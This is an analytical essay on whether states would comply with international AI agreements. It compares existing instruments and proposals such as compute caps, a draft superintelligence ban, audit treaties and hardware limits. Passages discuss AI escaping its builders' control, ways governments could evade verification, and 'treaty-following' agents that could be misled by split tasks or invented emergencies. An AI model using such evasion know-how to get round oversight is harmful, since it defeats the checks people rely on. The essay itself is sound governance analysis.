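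Brewster's most damaging objection is that the reputation theory fits any result unless someone can estimate the harm to a state's reputation before it decides. Otherwise, the theory's defenders can explain compliance by saying the harm would have been large, and cheating by saying it would have been small. Chayes and Chayes made the same complaint about the maxim that states keep treaties only when it suits them. Reputation probably helps when outsiders can see the breach, care about that particular conduct and can easily deal with other states instead, but it is a weak constraint on a state they cannot do without.

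### Which factors the cases can tell apart

The table's 13 cases can't cover every combination of its five factors, since there would be 32 combinations even if each factor were simply high or low. Several factors also vary together. For example, the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention differ in temptation, detection and punishment, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

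Comparing duties within a single regime holds more constant than comparing different treaties, and several such comparisons suggest that states comply better when outsiders can see a breach. Russia destroyed the chemical weapons it had declared but, according to Britain, kept others that inspectors never saw. Governments passed money-laundering laws more readily than they applied them. Lupu found that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights did more to protect free speech than to prevent torture, which is easier to hide. In each case, the visible duty may also have been less burdensome, so visibility probably explains only part of the difference in compliance.

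There is similar evidence that domestic politics affects whether treaties hold. When the United States lost WTO cases, it complied far more often if the president could act alone than if Congress had to change a law. The treaty, the country and the form of the penalty were the same in both situations, so they can't explain the difference. Policies written into law may also have had stronger supporters, but that would still be a domestic cause.

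No comparison here cleanly isolates the effect of punishment. The threat of punishment plainly mattered in Syria and probably mattered in the American steel case, but neither the change from the GATT to the WTO nor the new rules for oil tankers shows how much penalties add. The Hoffman review offers broader evidence that enforcement helps, though it has problems with selection. The cases therefore give good reason to think that penalties help, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

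Depth is even harder to isolate, because the same promise can demand a lot from one country and little from another. The ban on biological weapons, for example, demanded much more of the Soviet Union than of the United States. The table broadly fits the prediction of Downs and colleagues that deep promises need strong penalties. The torture and biological weapons treaties demanded a lot from some members without effective penalties, and those members often ignored them. But both treaties also covered conduct that is easy to hide, so the difficulty of detecting violations could also explain their failures.

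The table also omits the size of the offending state. The difference between what the United States and a small country can do without consequences is at least as large as any difference between kinds of treaty.

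## What proposed AI agreements would bind states to do

The only binding treaty on AI that governments have opened for signature does not limit how powerful an AI system may become. Agreements that would set such limits exist only as proposals by researchers and campaigners. This treaty and the proposals can be compared with older treaties on five points: whom they bind, what they require, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how a party can leave.

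### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention, opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people must be able to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and governments must have procedures for assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems. Parties must also consider whether to ban particular uses, but they don't have to ban any. Because of the word "maintain", a state whose laws already meet the standard can join without changing them.

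The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its own AI Act.

The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train the world's most powerful model, and an army could adopt it, without the convention applying to the training or the military use.

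Each party to the convention must report to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up its own independent body to oversee compliance. The convention provides for no outside inspections or penalties. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. When Albania signed in June 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China (Council of Europe 2026). The status list in the Dutch government's treaty database shows only one ratification, by the European Union (EU) in May 2026, and has no entry later than Albania's signature (*Council of Europe Framework Convention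 on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention was therefore not in force at that point, and the EU's ratification doesn't count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU also had little to change, since it had adopted its AI Act three months before the convention opened for signature.

### Forums and voluntary promises

The United Nations has so far created forums to discuss AI but has not set limits on it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy. Neither body deals with military uses or imposes obligations on states.

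In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and share AI with poorer countries. As he announced it, the plan contained no limits on AI development, no inspections and no penalties. An organisation like this could still acquire such powers later. The IAEA, for example, opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a larger role.

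Some voluntary commitments are stricter on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

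Government AI safety institutes do some of the checking by testing models for dangerous abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that developers often cooperate with them. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose public trust, or violate domestic law if it misled customers, but it does not breach a duty to any state. It can usually withdraw the promise by rewriting its policy. Governments treat their own declarations on AI as equally optional. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration issued at the end of the Paris summit in February 2025, even though it was not legally binding.

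### Autonomous weapons

States have come closest to negotiating a binding limit on AI in their talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

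The parties met in November 2026 to decide what to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons on 29 October. The Peruvian diplomat preparing the decision had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

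After an all-night session, the parties to UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

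The supporters could negotiate a binding treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s after the parties to this same convention failed to agree on a full ban. They got their treaty quickly, but without the United States, Russia or China.

### Limits on training computation

Most proposals to control advanced AI would limit training, the process in which computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one simple calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Roughly,

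training computation = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of capacity used

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them running at 40 percent of capacity would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Scholefield and colleagues explain that this measure is popular because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which lets governments count them and restrict access to them. But computation is only loosely linked to danger, and the thresholds at which regulation would begin in the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but imposes extra duties above that level, not a ban.

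A fixed cap on training computation also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, so a cap at 10²⁴ would no longer prevent anyone from building it. States can lower the cap, ban research into better methods, or accept that the agreement will slow progress without stopping it.

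### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest of these proposals, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft forbids states to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, it also restricts the steps that might lead there:

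| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the plan in advance, and a new agency can refuse it, monitor it or order a pause |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's council approve an exception |
| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned, with the same possibility of an exception |

The draft stresses that it was not written by policymakers and describes these numbers as guesses. The agency's head could change them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it. A state could therefore be bound by a tighter limit that it had voted against, as under the Montreal Protocol.

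The new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would mainly monitor chips. Within 120 days, parties would have to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sites declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40 percent of capacity, would need about 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and five years to reach the ban. A single group small enough to escape monitoring could therefore do little harm, but many groups working together could do more. So the draft restricts research on such distributed training, and the agency would decide whether to ban it or only monitor it.

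The agency could monitor the declared sites with inspectors, cameras and power readings, and rerun a sample of the work to check the operator's reports. It would also track new chips from the factory. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the treaty, which would give those states a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did.

If a party suspected a secret site, a majority of the agency's 15-member council could order an inspection, and the host state would have 24 hours to grant access. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto. The host state would have to approve the inspectors and could stall by withholding approval, although the agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors ready.

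The research rules would be much harder to check, because a few people can improve an algorithm without the kind of equipment that reveals a weapons programme. States would have to restrict work on better training methods and more powerful AI chips, and punish people who broke the rules. The agency could interview researchers, monitor their workplaces and place auditors in selected organisations. Whistleblowers would have a right to protection, including asylum.

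After a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities concerned without the council's permission, even in a country that had never joined the agreement. The council would review the attack afterwards.

This goes far beyond the penalties in any of the older treaties, and its legal basis is doubtful. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not consented to it. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. The draft relies on self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Many governments also reject pre-emptive self-defence, even against armies.

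A party could leave on 12 months' notice, using the same "extraordinary events" formula as the nuclear treaties. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would no longer be bound by the agency's rules, but other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Audits that can stop a model

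Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic agreement, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a computation threshold as long as auditors judged the risks acceptable. The government safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and examine models during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Other auditors would check each developer's security and its procedures for managing risk.

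The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and they think it could work only if the United States and China both joined. Several other proposals would let an international laboratory build models that are prohibited for everyone else, but Scholefield and colleagues reject this exemption.

The proposal depends on the audits, and the science behind them is immature. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score, and that no set of tests can cover every possible danger. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Two honest institutes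 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The most thorough tests of an AI model require access to its inner workings, which a government may allow only its own testing institute to have. In that case, American and Chinese officials would each evaluate only their own country's models and would have to trust the other side's results.

Checking computation is easier. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into the chips. They suggest an international body could carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion.

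The proposal leaves enforcement to the member states and specifies neither penalties for violations nor terms for withdrawal. If the final treaty also lacked withdrawal terms, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and a state might have no right to leave. Scholefield and colleagues favour attracting members by sharing the benefits of AI and restricting trade with non-members. They cite the Hoffman review's findings on trade treaties and enforcement in support of the trade restrictions.

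### A temporary cap with a way out

Finke starts from a cap on training computation and asks how it should end. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed, while a few states with weaker AI industries have not. He deliberately assumes that signatories can't shut down a cheat's computers by holding keys to one another's chips, though some researchers hope this will be possible. Great powers would then face only minor material consequences for a breach, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

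The cap would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

Finke finds a drawback in every condition he considers for ending the cap. A period without serious AI accidents would be easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want experts to decide for them. A fixed end date is clear, but companies can prepare to expand the moment the cap expires. Under his own design, an extension requires agreement, so a state that wants the cap gone can refuse to agree and wait for it to lapse, without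 breaching anything or giving notice.

A state could also withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario where an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest that a leading data centre has been built so far is about four months. A signatory that gave notice when the work began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider could start training. With a year's notice, it would be bound for another eight months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

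This notice period protects a state that fears falling behind an outsider, but it gives the other signatories little warning. If the departing state already has its chips in place and needs three months to train a model, its rivals have seven months from the notice until the system is finished. Under the draft ban on superintelligence, they would have at least a year, plus however long the state needed to replace the chips it had surrendered.

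### The instruments compared

Only the Council of Europe's convention has a final text that states can ratify. The entries for the three proposals describe what each would require if states adopted it as written.

| Instrument | Who is bound | To what | How others check | What follows a breach | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the European Union | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law; defence and most research exempt | Reports, national oversight bodies | Negotiation | About three months' notice |
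| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Discussion and scientific advice | Not applicable | Nothing | A state can stop taking part |
| Autonomous weapons instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Future members | Cooperation, with no limits on AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Seoul commitments | Companies, but not legally | Publish risk limits and stay within them | Mostly the companies themselves, some government tests | Loss of trust | The company changes its policy |
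| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Parties, with force possible against outsiders too | No superintelligence, no training above 10²⁴ operations, restricted research | Chip tracking, constant monitoring, inspections at short notice | Sanctions, seizure of hardware, military attack | 12 months' notice, after giving up chips |
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Parties, including the United States and China | Audit models above a threshold and pause those with unacceptable risks | Government safety institutes, supply-chain records, inspections | Not specified | Not specified |
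| Temporary cap of Finke | NATO members and China | A cap on training computation for five years | Left to other proposals | Mainly loss of reputation | Four months' notice, or refusal to extend |

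## Whether the record of trade law carries over to AI

Some writers on AI governance already cite the WTO, but they infer less from it than supporters of an AI treaty often do. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose co-leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, credits the WTO's binding arbitration with keeping trade orderly. It concludes that AI governance could learn from this how to design "transparent, impartial, and enforceable dispute resolution mechanisms". An appendix also lists the WTO as a precedent for fair access to chips, computing power and data. But the paper cautions against simply copying existing institutions, because AI's risks spread more widely and are harder to define.

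The World Economic Forum's *An Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence and International Trade* (2024) calls the WTO one of the few effective places for governments to discuss generative AI and align their rules. It warns that conflicting national rules could obstruct trade.

Both arguments are about what an institution could do. Neither shows that states which obey trade rulings would also obey limits on powerful AI. The World Internet Conference also describes the WTO as it worked before its appeals court stopped functioning.

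Other writers prefer models other than the WTO. Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* points out that governments designed the WTO mainly for trade in goods and gave it only a limited role in digital services. It argues that a global AI treaty is unlikely and recommends free trade agreements instead. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) takes as his model the IAEA, which was founded on a bargain that gave states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for checks on how they used it. He imagines a similar agency enforcing a few "red lines", such as a ban on AI that nobody can contain.

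### From tariffs to training runs

The WTO's record is most relevant to AI rules that a state would gain little by breaking. If governments agreed to accept each other's safety certificates for AI products, a government that refused foreign certificates would protect local firms, much as an illegal import quota does, and foreign companies would complain. But a state that secretly exceeded a limit on the most powerful AI systems might gain a lasting military lead. The WTO caps retaliation at the harm a breach does to the complaining country's trade, and a penalty of that size would not deter a government that expected to become dominant.

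Breaches of tariff rules are also hard to hide. A government has to tell its customs officers what to charge, and the companies that pay the tariff know at once. An AI training run, by contrast, can happen without anyone abroad knowing. The largest runs leave traces because they use thousands of chips for months, but a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' files.

Slow WTO rulings are tolerable because most trade barriers do harm gradually, and removing them stops it. An AI training run can finish within months, and a ruling three years later would not undo whatever the state had done with the model. The World Internet Conference notes that international rule-making takes years while AI changes monthly or even weekly, which is a good reason for an AI agreement not to copy the WTO's timetable.

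A country hurt by an illegal tariff can respond with a tariff of its own. The equivalent for AI would be to resume training, but that threat works only if the injured state is close enough behind to catch up. Resuming training would also add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce, as burning more coal in response to Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto would have done. States could instead cut off chip exports. Hatz describes a more drastic proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. An attack could come in time, but only if a state noticed the attempt early and was willing to risk a war.

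An AI agreement is easier in some ways because so few countries lead in AI. The WTO has more than 160 members, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the competition as a game between two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated. Two governments can negotiate faster and watch each other more closely. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), though neither step limits what they may build. But an agreement between two countries would probably collapse if either left. Other countries would also matter more if cheaper training methods let them build dangerous systems.

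Trade rules have domestic supporters because retaliation costs exporters money. Limits on AI also have supporters. The think tank IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several American AI companies backed slower development that September, though critics warned that government intervention could protect established firms.

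Governments also face pressure against limiting AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that technology lobbyists seem to have turned Congress away from regulation by arguing that it would help China, while the Chinese government retreated from its own proposals for stricter safety rules. An AI company might profit if its government broke a limit, so its support for the limit may be less dependable than exporters' support for trade rules, since a trade war hurts exporters at once.

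Security exceptions would cause more trouble in an AI agreement than they do in trade. Steel is mostly a commercial product, so a government that protects it on security grounds has to stretch the exception, and WTO panels have objected. Powerful AI plainly affects national security, so a similar exception could excuse almost any breach. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this problem by leaving out defence. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* lists that omission among the criticisms of the convention. Nuclear treaties instead let a state withdraw after a notice period, which at least warns the other parties.

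### When nobody could punish a breach

The usual condition for a self-enforcing agreement assumes that other states can still respond after a breach. Suppose instead that a breach wins a prize worth W in total, and that the winner becomes too powerful for anyone to punish. With R again as the benefit per period and d as the weight on the next one, compliance now pays only if

R ÷ (1 − d) ≥ W

With R at 3 and d at 0.9, compliance is worth 30, so a prize of 60 is enough to make the state break the agreement. Writing a harsher penalty into the treaty doesn't change this if nobody can impose it once the state has won. A more patient state would value compliance more, but d would have to reach 0.95 for compliance to be worth as much as the prize.

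A treaty can also raise R by requiring states to give up less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI.

The calculation changes if the system might escape the control of the state that builds it. Suppose a breach has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs the state L. Its expected value is then

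(1 − p) × W − p × L

With a 30 percent chance of losing 100, this comes to 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100, or 12. That is less than 30, so compliance pays even though nobody would punish a breach. The result depends heavily on how likely the government thinks the disaster is:

| Chance of disaster, as the government sees it | Expected value of a breach | Better choice if compliance is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
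| 0% | 60 | Breach |
| 10% | 44 | Breach |
| 18.75% | 30 | Equal |
| 30% | 12 | Compliance |

Raising a state's estimate of the risk from 10 to 30 percent reduces the value of a breach by 32, as much as a certain penalty of 32 would. Beliefs about shared danger can therefore matter as much as penalties, and they may be all that restrains a state that expects to escape punishment. But both governments need to hold these beliefs. If one puts the risk at 30 percent and the other at 10 percent, the less worried government will still cheat, even though the average of the two estimates is above the break-even point.

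Short terms in office make this worse. If a government has a 25 percent chance of losing power each period, its effective d falls from 0.9 to 0.675 and compliance is worth only about 9. It would then prefer the gamble worth 12, assuming the prize or disaster came immediately.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a reason to expect the rewards and dangers of superintelligence to rise together. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power. If so, the paper argues, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. This is a strong argument about how bad a loss of control would be, but it does little to show how likely one is, so a government that trusts its engineers could accept it and still race.

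Even governments that fear the disaster may race if they expect their rival to. Keep the same numbers, and suppose that the chance of disaster rises to 40 percent if both states race, with each equally likely to win if there is no disaster. These are one state's payoffs:

| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state complies | 30 | −30 |
| This state races | 12 | −22 |

A state does better by complying if its rival complies, but if the rival races, the state faces the disaster anyway and does slightly better by racing too. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

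Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" and find it in one region of their model, which assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would do enough harm, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would do little harm, both race, especially when they are almost level. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up.

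They think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe. The poll measures what the American public wants, but the model depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, which is much harder to find out.

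Fudenberg and Koh show when fast detection helps. In their model, two companies choose how quickly to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the simplest case this risk is constant, and the outcome depends on two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g) × (α − β)

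upper threshold = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI development. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

- If the risk is below 0.5, lasting restraint fails, because either company would gain by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable. Restraint lasts only if each company finds out soon enough when the other breaks it.
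- Above 1, restraint is stable however long a company can hide its progress, and all-out racing is not.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because a company that waits for it gives up less growth. With g at 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the companies in their model know how large the risk is, and the leader never becomes able to stop its rival. Governments disagree about the risk, and some may be racing because they hope to gain the ability to stop their rivals. The model is therefore stronger evidence that shared danger can lead to restraint than that it will do so in practice.

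### What outsiders could check

Baker and colleagues examine how states could verify rules on large-scale AI, by which they mean work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that each declared model came from the training the state reported and passed the required tests. They would also have to establish that known data centres were doing no undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden other chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of doing this:

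| Method | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip has been running | Unsolved technical problems; some existing chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data match the declared work | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
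| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The power meters would work much like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. If a data centre's electricity use implies 100 units of computing and its declared jobs add up to 80, the operator has to explain the other 20. Neither method can reveal a site that nobody has declared.

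Using several detection methods makes cheating riskier. If each of six methods had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would together catch it 66 percent of the time, and all six would catch it 88 percent. But a government that can intimidate its staff may defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the real figures would probably be lower.

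Baker and colleagues say the timetable depends on research progress, and they do not promise a system within a set number of years. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing chips, but they would first have to design these devices, and both sides would have to vet them. Features inside the chips would probably take longest, because chipmakers would have to adopt new designs. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until the research advances.

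Some of this work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that puts network taps on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns parts of the chips' work to check it. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds this equipment and has an interest in its success. Even if these pilots work, a treaty would cover sites far larger than a rack.

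In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint group of American, Chinese and other researchers argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The involvement of researchers from both countries matters because neither side can rely on a device that only the other trusts. Inspection equipment could also leak a company's models or a government's secrets.

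Good verification would still leave two problems. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, inspectors might prove that a model stayed below a computing limit without showing that it was safe. They might also discover a violation only after it had succeeded. If inspectors need six months to confirm a secret training run that takes three, they would be too late to stop it.

### Building the rules into chips and AI agents

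If punishment might come too late, an agreement has to make breaches difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to withholding tax from wages, which leaves less to recover later. They propose tamper-proof limits on how much computing a group of chips can do, along with licences that the chips would need to keep running. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

Looser controls are sometimes more stable than strict ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement gives the first state to cheat the smallest advantage. If both sides can abandon the rules quickly, the victim of a breach can restart its own programme at once, which limits the cheater's lead. Rules built into hardware may be more stable when even a short breach could be decisive or catastrophic. The better design therefore depends on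 how much a state could achieve before its rival reacts.

*Treaty-Following AI* would apply the same idea to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A treaty-following agent would obey the state that uses it but refuse to do anything that violated a designated treaty. If a treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, for example, an intelligence agency could use the agent to defend its own country's grid but not to attack another's. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and on new treaties written for them. It favours treating an agent's actions as those of the state, so a breach by the agent would also be a breach by its government.

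The idea could strengthen the official routines that Chayes and Chayes credit for much compliance, because a minister who wanted to violate the agreement would have to replace the agent instead of persuading a subordinate. Other states might also need less access to secret operations if they could confirm how the agent worked.

One serious objection is that a government could show inspectors an AI agent that follows treaties and secretly use another without that restriction. Outsiders would have to verify which model was running on which chips, a problem that Amodo and others are still trying to solve.

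Treaties are also often vague, and American and Chinese AI agents might interpret the same clause differently. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests using the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or a special tribunal. A tribunal could settle the meaning for future cases, but an agent would often have to act before the tribunal ruled. The agent would also depend on the facts it received, so a government could mislead it by dividing a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks or inventing an emergency that triggered an exception.

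The most basic difficulty is that developers would have to make the agents reliably obey a treaty. People who want to limit advanced AI often doubt that it can be made to reliably obey anything. The proposal therefore seems more useful for controlling what fairly trustworthy agents do than for preventing states from building dangerous new ones. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that technical, legal and political hurdles remain.

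### Whether arms control is a better guide

Critics of the WTO comparison say that trade is too easy a case. A government that loses a trade dispute has to disappoint an industry, but its survival is not at stake. Even so, the United States broke major trade rules in 2025. This is a good reason not to infer from compliance with tariff rulings that states would obey AI limits, but it doesn't show that such limits must fail. An uncontrollable AI system might destroy the country that builds it, whereas breaking a tariff promise carries little such risk. If leaders believed this, they would have a reason to comply that they never had with trade rules.

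Arms control is a closer match to AI agreements than trade law is, and it has sometimes worked. New START had two main parties, regular inspections and limits that both sides kept for years. One reason may be that cheating offered little advantage, since each country had more than a thousand deployed warheads and neither could have disarmed the other by hiding a few dozen more.

An AI agreement could copy this feature by setting its cap far below the level thought to be dangerous. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and the danger begins at 10²⁷. A secret site with 100,000 H100 chips would need about ten months to reach 10²⁷, which gives inspectors time to find it. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and the margin shrinks as methods improve. If the computation needed halves every year, then after three years the same site would need only about five weeks.

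The failures of arms control are relevant too. The Soviet Union hid part of its biological weapons programme inside a nominally civilian organisation, and AI research also has many civilian uses. Critics cited by Hatz add that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz also describes Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. It found that sharing information about the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. AI verification would probably face the same problem.

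*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, lists how to respond to confirmed violations as one of the open questions for AI governance. The slow response to North Korea shows why that question matters.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that partial constraint would still be worth having. If an agreement cut the chance of an AI disaster from 5 to 3 percent a year, even with some violations, the risk over ten years would fall from about 40 to 26 percent. A delay could also be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

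This reply is persuasive if the agreement slows all the leading states, but much weaker if only the cautious ones comply. As Baker and colleagues point out, one-sided restraint can put a state at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. It could even increase the danger by giving the lead to a government that takes fewer precautions. Partial compliance by both rivals may therefore be safer than perfect compliance by one, although the second could look just as good in a count of how many states complied.
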